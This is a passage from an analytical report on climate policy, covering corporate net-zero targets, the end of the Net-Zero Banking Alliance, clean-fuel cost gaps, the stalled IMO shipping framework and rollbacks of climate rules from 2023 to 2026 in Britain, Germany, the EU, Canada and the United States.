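Companies followed governments in setting net-zero targets. In December 2020, 417 of the roughly 2,000 large listed companies that Net Zero Tracker follows had them. By September 2025 the number was 1,245, or 63 percent. The share was 64 percent in November 2026, according to Sustainability Online's *64% of the world's largest companies have net-zero targets* (2026), so growth has almost stopped.

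Companies probably had several motives. Investors and large customers were asking for targets, governments had just promised policies that would affect them, and a target for 2050 was easy to announce. Almost all large companies in Britain and Japan have one, which suggests that national targets matter. But China also has a national target, and 42 percent of the companies with no emissions target of any kind are based there. In the United States, the number of companies with net-zero targets rose from 279 to 304 in the year the federal government dropped its own. Many of these companies also sell in Europe and Asia, where the national targets remain.

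Few of the targets came with a credible plan. Straub and colleagues checked whether each company had basics such as interim goals, full coverage of its emissions, regular progress reports and openness about carbon credits. Only 90 of the 1,245 companies (7 percent) met the minimum. More than a quarter planned to use carbon removals, but only 4 percent had set a separate target for them.

That check covers what companies publish, not whether their emissions fell. Straub and colleagues cite an analysis by the accounting firm PwC, which found that two-thirds of the companies that disclosed their climate targets were on track to meet them. That is more encouraging, but the companies reported their own progress, and some may have set easy targets.

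The oil companies BP, Shell and Equinor have since weakened their near-term targets for emissions or clean energy. Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2026* (2026) includes the group's first study of companies that quietly changed their climate targets. It also reports that 92 percent of the governments and companies it follows kept the same or a similar status over the year, though that figure seems to include those that never had a target.

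### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

The financial industry's joint promises did worse than those of individual companies. In 2021 banks formed the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, a UN-backed group whose members promised to align their lending with net zero. It had nearly 150 members at its peak.

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began to shrink after Trump won the presidential election in November 2024. Six large American banks left, including JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and Bank of America, and Canadian and Japanese banks followed, TerraDaily reports. HSBC and Barclays also left. Some American lawmakers had alleged that membership broke competition law, according to Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (2025). The alliance made its rules more flexible in April 2025 to try to keep its members, but they voted in October to close it. Banks can still use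 its guidance.

A similar group for asset managers had already suspended its work that year, shortly after BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left (ESG Dive, 2025).

Solar panels and batteries were cheaper when the banks left the alliance than when they formed it. But a bank that refuses to lend to an oil company loses that company's interest and fees, however cheap solar panels are. Once American politicians made membership a legal risk, banks had more to lose by staying than by leaving. This supports the sceptics, who expect political power and profit to matter more than the price of the substitute.

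### Pledges in 2026 and how far they count as limits

In its 2026 survey, Net Zero Tracker counted net-zero targets in 137 of 198 countries and territories, the same number as a year earlier. In 2025 the targets covered 77 percent of the world economy and 74 percent of emissions. The American withdrawal had cut the economic share from 93 percent, but counting the 19 states that still had their own targets would raise it to 83 percent.

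Of the 137 national targets in 2025, 67 percent were in law or formal policy, up from 52 percent in 2024. Part of that rise may come from changes in counting, because the researchers had begun to replace Climate Ambition Alliance entries with each country's later submissions to the UN.

Far fewer countries have put their target into law. Our World in Data's *Which countries have set a net-zero emissions target?* (2026), which uses Net Zero Tracker's data, separates targets in law from those in policy documents and those that are only public pledges. GlobeChart gives a total of 33 countries with a target in law, and *US and Iran Stand Alone as World's Only Major Polluters*, an article that credits Net Zero Tracker, gives 34. Neither source is authoritative, but if they are about right, roughly a quarter of the countries with a target have made it law.

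Even a legal net-zero target usually binds only the government, and by itself puts no limit on a factory or a car owner. Britain's law is one of the stronger ones because it sets five-yearly carbon budgets, which cap the whole country's emissions and let campaigners take ministers to court over inadequate plans. Yet when the Committee on Climate Change recommended net zero in 2019, Britain was already on course to miss its budgets for 2023 to 2032. The committee also found that the country still had no serious plan for replacing gas heating.

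Net-zero targets would lower forecast warming by half a degree or more if countries met them, but current policies would deliver almost none of that reduction. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports the UN Environment Programme's latest estimates, which put warming by 2100 at 2.8°C under current policies. Warming would be 2.6°C if countries also kept their nearer-term climate pledges and continued with similar efforts, and about 2.1°C if they met their net-zero targets as well. The research project Climate Action Tracker estimates 2.7, 2.6 and 1.9°C for the same three cases, according to Axadle's *Report warns world faces 'irrecoverable overshoot' on warming without rapid action*.

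The political scientist Thomas Hale, a co-author of the 2025 survey, has described a "conveyor belt" that carries voluntary promises towards binding rules. The survey cites a steady rise in national climate regulation as evidence. The UN's estimates suggest that this process is slow. The gap between climate pledges and current policies appeared to narrow in 2026, but mostly because the UN no longer counts the American pledge.

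## Shipping, aviation, steel and cement: limits without cheap substitutes

Governments can replace coal plants with cheap solar and wind farms. In shipping, aviation, steel and cement, the main "hard-to-abate" sectors, the clean option still costs much more than the polluting one. If governments set strict limits only where clean substitutes are cheap, we would expect these sectors to have weak limits or none.

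### How large the cost gaps are

| Product | Polluting version | Clean version | Place and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship fuel, per gigajoule of energy | $22.78 for fuel oil | $48.47 for sustainable methanol | Singapore, October 2026 |
| Jet fuel, per tonne | €734 | €2,085 for biofuel, about €7,700 for synthetic fuel | EU, 2024 |
| Energy source for one tonne of steel | Roughly €150 of coal | Roughly €440 of renewable hydrogen | EU, 2024 |
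| Cement, per tonne | Roughly $100 | $24–72 more for carbon capture alone | Worldwide, 2021 |

The ship fuel prices are from Cyprus Mail's *IMO chief warns of another six-month delay* (2026), and the jet fuel prices are from the EU's aviation safety agency. The steel row assumes 55 kilograms of hydrogen per tonne at about €8 a kilogram, an estimate by the EU's agency for energy regulators. The cement row uses the International Energy Agency's range of $40 to $120 for capturing a tonne of carbon dioxide and leaves out the cost of transporting and storing the gas.

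The gaps are also large per tonne of emissions avoided. Switching a ship to the methanol costs about $345 per tonne avoided if the fuel cuts emissions by about 80 percent. Switching aircraft to biofuel costs about €450 per tonne avoided if each tonne of fuel avoids three tonnes of emissions. Britain's carbon tax on power stations needed to reach only £18 a tonne to help push out coal.

### How the Net-Zero Framework would work

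The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has 176 member states. Its Net-Zero Framework would apply to ships over 5,000 gross tonnage, which produce about 85 percent of the industry's emissions. IMO says the framework has two linked parts, a fuel standard and a price on emissions that exceed it.

The standard limits the greenhouse gases emitted for each unit of energy a ship uses, from producing the fuel to burning it. The average is now 93.3 kilograms per gigajoule. Each ship would have two yearly targets, a base target and a stricter "direct compliance" target. Until 2030 the charge would be $380 for each tonne emitted above the base target and $100 for each tonne between the two targets. The money would go into an IMO fund that rewards ships using very clean fuel and helps poorer countries.

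The targets below are from Bunker Index (2025). The last column applies the two prices to a ship that burns only average fuel.

| Year | Base target | Direct compliance target | Fee per gigajoule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 4% below average | 17% below average | $2.63 |
| 2030 | 8% | 21% | $4.05 |
| 2035 | 30% | 43% | $11.85, if the prices stay the same |

In 2028 such a ship would exceed the base target by 3.73 kilograms per gigajoule, which costs $1.42 at $380 a tonne. Another 12.13 kilograms fall between the two targets and cost $1.21. Together these charges add about 12 percent to the October 2026 price of fuel oil. The fee averages $28 a tonne across all the ship's emissions, which fits the finding in *From compromise to consequence*, a university report, that most ships would face a marginal cost well below $100 a tonne.

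Methanol costs $25.69 more per gigajoule than fuel oil, so few owners would switch just to avoid a $2.63 fee. In *Impact of the IMO's draft Net Zero Framework* (2025), the campaign group Transport & Environment expects ships to cut emissions to the base target and then pay the $100 fee, because even the cheapest compliant fuel costs more than that.

A ship that beats both targets would do much better. One burning methanol at 19 kilograms per gigajoule, the highest level that the IMO counts as near-zero, would earn credits for the 58 kilograms between its emissions and the stricter target. According to DNV's *GHG Fuel Intensity (GFI)*, other ships could use the credits only in place of the $380 fee, so they would be worth at most about $22 per gigajoule of methanol. Together with the $2.63 fee that the methanol ship avoids, the credits could cover almost all of its extra fuel cost, even before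 any reward from the fund.

But the credits from one methanol ship would cover the $380 fees of about 16 similar ships burning fuel oil. In 2028, once methanol supplied about 6 percent of the fleet's energy, the supply of credits would exceed demand and their price would fall. The framework would therefore support a few early users of clean fuel while charging other ships modest fees. It would become stricter in the 2030s, but governments have not yet set the prices for those years.

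### Approval, adjournment and delay

An IMO committee approved the framework in April 2025. According to *Who Gets to Tax the Seas?* (Zaritsky and Patrick, 2026), 63 delegations backed it even though American diplomats had walked out of the talks and threatened "reciprocal measures" against its supporters. Formal adoption needed a two-thirds majority of the voting countries that belong to the relevant pollution treaty. This looked achievable, because support among those voting in April was 89 percent, according to ENGINE's *IMO Net-Zero Framework vote delayed by one year after chaos session*.

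The United States then made its threats more specific. Four government departments issued a joint statement against the framework in August. Just before the October meeting, the United States listed possible measures against countries that supported it, including port access restrictions, visa restrictions, sanctions and port fees (Beveridge & Diamond's *Net Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year* (2025)). President Trump also attacked the plan on social media.

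On 17 October Saudi Arabia proposed adjourning the meeting for a year. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions, Lloyd's List reported. China and Russia voted for the delay, and most EU countries against it. Greece and Cyprus, which have large shipping industries, abstained. Some countries that had backed the framework in April supported the adjournment, according to Argus Media's *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025).

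Supporters also worried that objections could defeat the rules even after a narrow win. After adoption, countries have at least ten months to object, and the rules fail if the objectors represent a third of the treaty's members or half of the world's merchant tonnage. Liberia and Panama, which both opposed the framework, together register roughly 30 percent of that tonnage.

The talks resumed in spring 2026, after the United States had asked the IMO to drop the framework. The IMO kept it, and between 55 and 59 countries supported it, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Delays Decisions but Maps Steps for Net-Zero Framework* (2026). But members could now propose changes, and Liberia's alternative stayed under discussion. Another round of talks in September left the text largely unchanged.

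An IMO working group in late November ended without an agreed text. Researchers at University College London found that most of the states that spoke still favoured the approved design, but more of them wanted to let shipowners pay for clean projects directly instead of paying into the fund (Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026)). The American delegation said it could accept rules starting in 2029 if they included no carbon tax or IMO fund.

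The full committee met in London from 30 November to 4 December. On the first day, it decided to use the Friday that the IMO had reserved for an adoption vote for its own work, which moved any adoption into 2027. *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* (Schuler, 2026) reported that by 3 December, observers expected negotiations to continue in 2027 on a revised proposal that reopened the fuel targets and changed the two-tier structure. The rules would then start in 2029 instead of 2027. This outcome still depended on the committee approving its report the next day. Any substantial change to the text must circulate for six months before a vote.

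### Cost or threats?

The October adjournment is hard to explain by cost. Governments were considering the same framework they had approved in April, and nothing suggests that clean fuel became much more expensive in those six months. What changed was the American campaign. In 2026 the disruption in the Strait of Hormuz made oil more expensive, which probably narrowed the price gap between fuel oil and methanol, yet governments moved further from agreement.

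The cost to American consumers doesn't explain Washington's opposition either. Zaritsky and Patrick cite an estimate of about $15 per American a year by 2030, or $1.25 a month, which is close to the $1 charge that more voters accepted than refused in Pielke's poll. They think the American government objects mainly to a tax that it would neither collect nor spend. The government also has an export to protect, since the United States is the largest exporter of liquefied natural gas. The chair of the US Federal Maritime Commission wants any scheme to count the gas as a compliant fuel.

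But high fuel costs probably made the agreement easier to break. If a country expected to gain $20 million a year from the framework but faced a 10 percent chance of American port fees costing it $300 million, the expected loss of $30 million would lead it to withdraw its support. If cheap methanol raised the gain to $100 million, the same threat would not be enough. The Gulf states and Russia stressed the affordability and availability of fuels, and shipping associations also asked governments to take the price of alternatives into account. In November 2026, 107 shipping organisations called for a compromise that drew on several proposals.

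One compromise under discussion would set weaker targets until 2040 and stricter ones afterwards (Tunagur and Saul, 2026, *Global Shipping Carbon Price Deal Unlikely as IMO Deadlock Persists*). That would address concerns about cost but not the American objection to a fund. The evidence suggests that American pressure stopped adoption in 2025, while expensive fuel has helped push the later talks towards a weaker deal.

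The EU has meanwhile limited shipping emissions on its own. Its carbon market has covered large ships since 2024, and a separate fuel rule required a 2 percent cut in emissions per unit of energy in 2025, rising to 80 percent in 2050. The EU adopted these limits without a cheap clean fuel available, though they too were lenient at first.

### Aviation

Since 2025, companies supplying fuel at EU airports have had to blend in at least 2 percent sustainable fuel. The minimum rises to 6 percent in 2030 and 70 percent in 2050, with a separate quota for synthetic fuel made from hydrogen and captured carbon dioxide. The fine for falling short is at least twice the price difference between sustainable and fossil fuel, so paying it costs more than complying.

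A strict fine was politically possible partly because the quota is small. At 2024 prices, replacing 2 percent of fossil fuel with biofuel adds less than 4 percent to the fuel bill. In 2030 the quota would add about 20 percent. More than half of that increase would come from synthetic fuel, which would supply only 1.2 percent of all fuel. In 2050, when the quota reaches 70 percent and half of that must be synthetic, fuel would cost nearly five times as much as without the rule. Airlines would struggle to pay that, so the later targets are credible only if clean fuel becomes much cheaper.

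Airlines have already asked the EU to postpone the 2030 requirement. In November 2025 the European Commission kept the targets and promised producers more money, so for now it is addressing the cost problem by supporting the technology.

The worldwide rule is much weaker. Governments agreed in 2016 on an offset scheme in which airlines pay for emission cuts elsewhere when international aviation's emissions exceed 85 percent of their 2019 level. Until 2027, countries can choose whether to take part. Burning a tonne of jet fuel releases about 3.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so if a credit costs $20 a tonne, offsetting all of it costs about $63. Biofuel costs over €1,300 more than the fuel it replaces, so an airline that can choose between the two will buy credits.

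### Steel and cement in the EU carbon market

Steel and cement companies in the EU carbon market still receive most of their permits free, unlike power stations. Governments justified this by the risk that production would move abroad. The number of free permits depends on the emissions of the cleanest tenth of plants, so an average plant must buy some.

In theory, free permits should encourage a steelmaker to cut emissions, since it could sell the permits it no longer needs. In practice, a company that replaced its blast furnace with a cleaner process risked losing its free permits, until a 2023 reform let converted plants keep them.

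The same reform began phasing out free permits for industries covered by a new border charge. It removes 2.5 percent of the permits in 2026, nearly half by 2030 and all by 2034. Importers of steel, cement and some other goods must buy certificates at the EU carbon price. They pay less while European producers still get free permits, and they can deduct any carbon price already paid abroad. The charge began in January 2026, but importers do not buy the first certificates until 2027.

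Suppose making a tonne of steel emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide, a permit costs €75, and the producer gets 1.6 free permits per tonne of steel in 2025. As free permits are phased out, the producer's carbon cost per tonne of steel rises from €30 in 2025 to about €88 in 2030 and €150 in 2034. Switching to hydrogen adds about €290 per tonne, based on the figures in the table. Even without free permits, the switch would pay only if the carbon price almost doubled or hydrogen fell to about €5.50 a kilogram.

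The EU decided to withdraw the free permits while hydrogen steel and carbon capture were still expensive, which counts against the idea that limits simply follow cheap substitutes. The border charge addressed a different obstacle, the "trade leakage" that Barrett described, by making foreign producers pay too. The remedy is incomplete because European exporters still compete abroad with producers that pay no carbon price. The Commission's July 2026 proposal to postpone the end of free permits for some companies also suggests that limits are hard to keep when substitutes are expensive, even after they have been announced.

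More than half of cement's emissions come from the limestone itself, so a cleaner fuel can't remove them. The first large cement plant to capture its carbon dioxide, at Brevik in Norway, began doing so in 2025. It captures about half of its emissions, and the Norwegian state paid most of the cost.

### Hydrogen steel projects that companies dropped

In June 2025 ArcelorMittal, one of the world's largest steelmakers, cancelled plans to replace blast furnaces in Bremen and Eisenhüttenstadt with plants that could run on hydrogen, giving up €1.3 billion in German subsidies. That year the American company Cleveland-Cliffs also dropped a hydrogen project in Ohio for which the federal government had offered up to $500 million. Thyssenkrupp kept building its plant in Duisburg but suspended its search for a hydrogen supplier. The Swedish start-up Stegra, which had said that early customers would pay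 20 to 30 percent extra for its steel, needed roughly €1 billion more to finish its plant.

These companies faced high energy prices and weak demand for steel as well as expensive hydrogen. Still, ArcelorMittal's decision is strong evidence that a construction grant alone will not produce a substitute when the company doubts it can run the plant at a profit. ArcelorMittal asked for a stronger border charge, which looks like the lobbying that the support-first view predicts, but it would probably have wanted protection from imports with or without a clean plant.

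Shipping has had similar cancellations. MundoMaritimo's *Transporte marítimo se aleja de la meta de alcanzar emisiones netas cero* (2026) reports that Pacific Basin cancelled two methanol-capable ships in April 2026 and ordered conventional ones. TotalEnergies dropped a $16 billion green ammonia project in Chile because of weak demand and high costs. Orders for ships that can use alternative fuels kept rising, but many of those ships will burn liquefied natural gas. Low-carbon fuels supply less than 1 percent of ships' energy, and the IMO's goal is at least 5 percent by 2030.

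### Which view fits

Governments do limit emissions in sectors that lack cheap substitutes, and the EU has limits in all four of these. But the limits adopted so far either require very little at first or come with free permits and offsets, and their strict stages are years away. Political feasibility depends on the cost gap multiplied by the amount of clean product the law requires. A government can require a fuel that costs ten times as much as the conventional one if it has to make up only 1 percent of the total.

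Governments write the later stages into law as a form of technology forcing, because the prospect of a future market may persuade companies to invest now. So far this has worked poorly in these sectors, and repeated delays give companies good reason to doubt the deadlines. That doubt is partly a result of high costs, because expensive clean fuel is one reason governments keep postponing the deadlines.

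The sceptics best explain the IMO adjournment. Their explanation fits the overall pattern less well, because steelmakers and airlines are politically powerful in Europe yet could not prevent limits there. The EU's 2030 quota for synthetic jet fuel will be a clearer test than the shipping talks, because the law and the fine are already in place while the fuel is still about ten times as expensive as ordinary jet fuel.

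## Government rollbacks of climate rules, 2023 to 2026

Between September 2023 and the end of 2026, Britain, Germany, Canada, the United States and the EU all weakened, delayed or repealed climate rules. Solar panels and batteries became cheaper for most of that time. Whether the rollbacks count against the view that cheap substitutes make rules politically possible depends on who had to pay for each rule and what the clean option cost them.

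### Britain

On 20 September 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, postponed the end of new petrol and diesel car sales from 2030 to 2035. Two months earlier his party had kept a parliamentary seat in west London by 495 votes after campaigning against the city's charge on older cars. Sunak also delayed a ban on new oil boilers from 2026 to 2035, exempted about a fifth of households from the planned 2035 phase-out of new gas boilers, and dropped plans for stricter insulation standards in rented homes. The same day, he raised the grant for a heat pump, an electric heater that draws warmth from the air or ground, from £5,000 to £7,500.

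Britain's delay of its ban on new petrol and diesel cars had less effect than it seemed to, because it applied to only a fifth of the market. A quota that began in January 2024 still required 80 percent of each large carmaker's sales to be zero-emission by 2030. Ford, which had invested to meet the 2030 date, criticised the delay.

In April 2025 the new Labour government restored the 2030 end date for sales of new cars that run only on petrol or diesel, but allowed sales of new hybrids until 2035 and cut the fine for missing the quota from £15,000 to £12,000 a car. Its Warm Homes Plan of January 2026 offered £15 billion in public money but did not restore the deadline for gas boilers or set a new one.

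In Britain in 2023, a typical heat pump cost more to buy and run than a gas boiler, while an electric car charged at home was already cheaper to run than a petrol car. A heat pump delivers about three units of heat per unit of electricity, and a gas boiler about 0.9 per unit of gas, so the heat pump is cheaper to run only if a unit of electricity costs less than about 3.3 times as much as a unit of gas. In 2023 it cost about four times as much.

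### Germany's heating law

Germany's 2023 heating law required new heating systems to use at least 65 percent renewable energy. Before the law passed, the government softened it by letting owners of existing buildings wait until their town had published a heating plan. The coalition that took office in 2025 promised to abolish it.

Parliament passed the replacement on 10 July 2026, according to the economics ministry, BMWE (2026), and it took effect on 29 July. The new law drops the 65 percent rule and the ban on fossil heating after 2044, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Klimaschutz*. Owners can install new gas and oil boilers if, from 2029, these burn a rising share of climate-neutral fuel, such as biomethane. The law sets that share only up to 2040, and nobody knows how much biomethane there will be or what it will cost.

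The ministry argued that the old rules had made owners put off renovation. It cited a survey in which almost 60 percent of private landlords planned no energy renovation, mainly because of unclear requirements, a lack of guidance and high costs (Bundesregierung (2026)). The survey can't show that the 65 percent rule caused the delays, because it doesn't estimate how many landlords would have renovated without the rule.

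The old law's cost to a household depended heavily on grants. Suppose a gas boiler costs €12,000, a heat pump costs €30,000, and the heat pump saves €600 a year in running costs. Without a grant, the household needs 30 years to recover the extra €18,000, longer than the equipment is likely to last. A grant for half the price cuts the extra cost to €3,000, which the household recovers in five years. Germany offered up to 70 percent, so a heat pump could be the cheaper choice, but only while the government kept funding the grants and the household could pay the rest.

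Tenants are in a worse position because they pay for the fuel but the landlord chooses the boiler. From 2028, landlords who install a new fossil-fuel boiler must pay half of its carbon costs and, for gas, half of the grid fees, according to Gegen-Hartz's *Vermieter müssen ihren Mietern einen Teil der Heizkosten bezahlen*. This gives landlords a reason to choose a heat pump, though a weaker one than the old rule did.

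The campaign group Deutsche Umwelthilfe filed a constitutional complaint in September, arguing that the extra emissions would push Germany over its emissions budget before 2033 (Solarserver's *DUH* (2026)). Deutschlandfunk's *Verfassungsbeschwerde* (2026) reports that another group, BUND, had gone to court by 30 November. The constitutional court ruled in 2021 that the state must protect the climate, so the complaints have some chance of success. Deutsche Umwelthilfe expects a decision to take at least a year, and the new law applies in the meantime.

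### The European Union

A 2023 EU law requires new cars to emit 100 percent less carbon dioxide from 2035 than in 2021, which in practice ends the sale of new petrol and diesel models. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed lowering the required cut to 90 percent and making carmakers offset the rest. France and Germany agreed in October 2026 to support a 90 percent cut without offsets, according to Mediafax's *Mașinile pe benzină și motorină, salvate după 2035*.

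The European Parliament's environment committee went further on 4 November, voting 48 to 30 for a target of 87.5 percent, with credits for low-carbon European steel meant to bring the total to 95 percent (The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers scale back 2035 car CO2 reduction targets amid industry pressure* (2026)). Under that target, one new car in eight could emit as much CO2 as the average new car of 2021 if the rest were electric. The committee also cut the 2030 target for vans from 50 to 35 percent. The full parliament was due to vote in December, and national governments still had to decide, according to an investors' article, *Verbrenner-Aus* (2026). Until both agree, the 100 percent rule remains law.

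The EU also delayed its new carbon market for heating and road fuel from 2027 to 2028, as governments feared the effect on household bills. This market is separate from the one for power stations and factories. Burning a litre of petrol releases about 2.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so a carbon price of €55 a tonne would add about 13 cents a litre before sales tax.

On 26 November 2026, the European Parliament voted by 341 to 224 to delay methane rules for imported oil, gas and coal (onvista's *EU-Parlament gibt grünes Licht für Aufschub von Klimaregeln* (2026)). Importers must show from 2029, instead of 2027, that their suppliers monitor and report leaks of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas. Importers had warned that they might not find enough fuel that met the standard.

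### Canada's consumer carbon tax

Canada began taxing carbon emissions from household fuels in 2019 at C$20 a tonne, and by April 2024 the rate was C$80. In October 2023 the government exempted heating oil for three years, which mainly helped the Atlantic provinces and led other provinces to demand similar exemptions. The Conservative opposition campaigned to "axe the tax". On 14 March 2025, his first day as prime minister, Mark Carney cut the rate to zero from 1 April. He won the election in April.

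The government had returned most of the money to families, with equal payments for families of the same size in each province. A family of four in Ontario received C$1,120 a year. If it burned 2,000 litres of petrol and 2,400 cubic metres of gas, it paid about C$720 in tax and came out C$400 ahead. Drivers saw the price of petrol every week but received the rebate only four times a year. Mildenberger, Lachapelle and colleagues (2022) found in *Limited impacts of carbon tax rebate programmes on public support for carbon pricing* that the rebates had won little support for the tax. Canadians who learned the true size of their rebate became more likely to think they were losing money.

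Canada kept its carbon price for industry. In February 2026 the government replaced its electric-car sales quota with a general emissions standard and brought back grants for buyers.

### The United States

In the United States, the 2025 reversals started with cuts to clean energy subsidies. A law that President Trump signed on 4 July 2025 ended the $7,500 tax credit for new electric cars after September and the credits for home solar panels and heat pumps after December. Wind and solar farms had to start construction within a year or be running by the end of 2027 to qualify for their credits. The law kept the credits for grid batteries, and CleanTechnica's *Don’t Blame Technology For The Start-And-Stop Transition To Clean Energy* reports that more developers have since switched to building these batteries.

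In February 2026 the EPA repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. It also scrapped the federal limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles, which had their legal basis in that finding. The first lawsuit followed within days. In mid-August the federal appeals court in Washington had still not set a timetable for the main arguments, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026) on Watts Up With That?, a blog that supports the repeal. On 5 October the court refused to suspend the repeal while it considers the case, according to Lotshaw's *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding* (2026).

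Congress also cancelled the federal permission California needed for its plan to end petrol-car sales by 2035. A lower court has since blocked a related EPA move to open California's permissions to cancellation, and the government has appealed (Goldberg (2026), in *Courts Can't Nix Calif. Waiver Moves, EPA Tells DC Circ*).

### Who paid

| Measure | Limit or support | Who paid first | Was the clean option cheaper for the buyer? | Latest position |
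|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK petrol-car deadline | Limit | Carmakers | Rarely to buy, often to run | 2030 again, hybrids until 2035 |
| UK boiler deadlines | Limit | Homeowners and landlords | No | No end date for gas boilers |
| German 65% heating rule | Limit | Building owners | Over its lifetime, with a large grant | Repealed, complaints in court |
| EU 2035 car rule | Limit | Carmakers | Rarely to buy, often to run | In force, weaker version under negotiation |
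| EU carbon price on heating and road fuel | Limit | Fuel suppliers, then households | Rarely to buy | Delayed to 2028 |
| Canadian consumer carbon tax | Limit | Households, who got rebates | Rarely to buy | Rate set to zero |
| US credits for electric cars and heat pumps | Support | Taxpayers | Rarely, without the credit | Ended in 2025 |
| US credits for wind and solar farms | Support | Taxpayers | In some places | Phasing out |
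| US vehicle emission limits | Limit | Carmakers | Rarely to buy | Repealed, case in court |

The cost answers are approximate because they depend on mileage, building age and local energy prices. The EU methane rule is not in the table because it requires monitoring rather than a substitute product.

### Studies of backlash

The best evidence that emission limits can lose votes comes from Milan, which began banning older cars from most of the city in 2019. In *The Political Consequences of Green Policies* (2024), Colantone, Di Lonardo and colleagues compared owners of banned diesel cars with owners of similar cars that fell just outside the ban. Owners of banned cars, who typically lost about €3,750, were 13.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the right-wing party Lega in that year's European election. Their views on the environment had not changed. Those who received compensation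 from local government were no more likely to switch to Lega, though this comparison is weaker because officials did not hand out the money at random.

The political scientist Erik Voeten studied a more gradual cost increase, caused by higher Dutch taxes on household gas. The taxes affected tenants who paid their own energy bills more than tenants whose rent included energy. Voeten compared the two groups over time and found that those who paid their own bills became about 5 to 6 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right. Many of them couldn't avoid the taxes by buying a heat pump because they didn't own the building.

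Jobs, as well as bills, affect how voters respond to climate policy. In Germany, Heddesheimer, Hilbig and Voeten found that once climate policy became a prominent issue, support for the far-right AfD grew more in places with many polluting jobs and among the people who held them. A study of Spain by Bolet, Green and González-Eguino suggests that governments can prevent this. In 2018 the Socialist government agreed with unions to close coal mines in return for early retirement, retraining and local investment. In the next election, the Socialists' vote share rose by about 2 percentage points in coal-mining towns relative to similar towns without mines.

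These studies measure votes, not repeals, and Milan's ban stayed in place, but they help explain why politicians expect trouble when a rule costs individual voters a lot of money. In Milan and Spain, compensation for the people who lost out seems to have mattered more than the price of the clean product, which fits the barrier of gains and losses that Pahle and colleagues describe.

### What survived

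Most of the limits on large companies are still in force. The EU and Britain kept their carbon markets for power stations and factories, although the EU may hand out free allowances for longer. In the deal that delayed the carbon price on household fuel, the EU also agreed to cut emissions by 90 percent from 1990 levels by 2040, with up to 5 percentage points of that coming from foreign credits. European countries mostly kept their coal closure dates, and most national net-zero targets remain in place, although many banks abandoned their joint net-zero pledge.

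Governments outside the United States also tended to replace limits with support. Sunak raised the heat-pump grant when he weakened the boiler rules, and Canada brought back electric-car grants when it dropped its quota. Germany is a partial exception, because its lower house voted in November 2026 to cut the tax relief for home energy renovation. According to *Millionen Eigentümer betroffen* in Deutsche Wirtschafts-Nachrichten, the relief would fall from 20 to 15 percent of the cost starting in 2027, a loss of €2,000 on a €40,000 renovation. The upper house still had to approve the cut.

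### The 2026 oil-price rise

Oil became much more expensive after the Strait of Hormuz closed in early 2026, which made electric cars cheaper to drive relative to petrol cars. If petrol rises by 30 cents a litre, someone who drives 12,000 kilometres a year in a car that uses 7 litres per 100 kilometres pays about €250 more a year. If only the cost gap mattered, governments would have found limits on petrol cars easier to keep. Pielke's version of the cheap-substitute view predicts that they would become harder to keep, because he thinks voters react to rising energy bills whatever causes them.

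Most of the year's decisions had causes that predated the fuel price shock. Germany's coalition promised in 2025 to abolish the heating law, and the Commission proposed weakening the car rule that December. Expensive fuel plausibly caused only the methane delay, whose supporters wanted to protect supplies and prevent price rises. But Vytenis Andriukaitis, a Lithuanian member of the European Parliament, cited energy prices, along with war and foreign competition, as a reason to revise the car rule (tv3.lt's *Europarlamentarai*). So far, politicians have used the shock more to justify relaxing rules than to strengthen them.

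### The Antalya climate summit

The annual UN climate conference in Antalya, Türkiye, ended on 22 November 2026, two days late and without its planned political agreement. The final draft did not mention fossil fuels, although governments had agreed in 2023 to move away from them, and it kept references to carbon capture (Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026)). The EU, Britain and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the draft.

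European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) blames the failure on a small group of countries that blocked any wording on fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung's *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026), written for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, instead blames the EU for threatening to walk out. It reports that many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its weakness on climate finance.

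Around 80 countries signed a separate pledge that electricity should supply 35 percent of the world's final energy by 2035, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). It now supplies about a fifth. Many governments were willing to promote electricity at a conference that could not agree to restrict fossil fuels. Cheap electric technology probably helped with the pledge, but it did not persuade oil exporters to accept a limit. The EU was inconsistent too, since its parliament voted to delay the methane rules four days after the conference ended.

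### Two readings of the reversals

Sceptics can argue that cheap technology failed to protect the rules. The United States is their strongest example, because its government has also obstructed clean power that needed little more money. In August 2025 it ordered work to stop on Revolution Wind, an offshore wind farm near Rhode Island that was about 80 percent complete. A judge let construction resume a month later. Cost does not explain stopping a project whose owners had already spent most of the money. The loss of the tax credits is also a problem for the view that subsidies create their own defenders, because most of the new factories were in Republican districts and several Republicans had asked their leaders to keep the credits.

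The reversals can be read as support for the view that limits depend on cheap substitutes. Solar farms and grid batteries had become cheap, but many of the weakened rules concerned boilers and cars, and British homeowners, German landlords and most car buyers still faced a higher purchase price for the clean option. This explanation fits Britain and Germany better than Canada, where many families gained money from the carbon tax and disliked it anyway, which suggests that the cost people notice may matter more than the one they bear.

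Neither reading fully explains the EU's car rule. Andriukaitis and another Lithuanian lawmaker told the news agency Elta that they doubted a weaker target would make cars much cheaper, so saving drivers money was unlikely to be the main purpose. Chinese companies made many of the cheap electric cars, and the EU put extra tariffs on electric cars from China in October 2024. A European carmaker that still earns most of its profit from petrol models has reason to resist the limit when a competitor makes the cheap substitute. France made its agreement with Germany conditional on a preference for European parts.

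## What statistical studies show about costs and the strictness of policy

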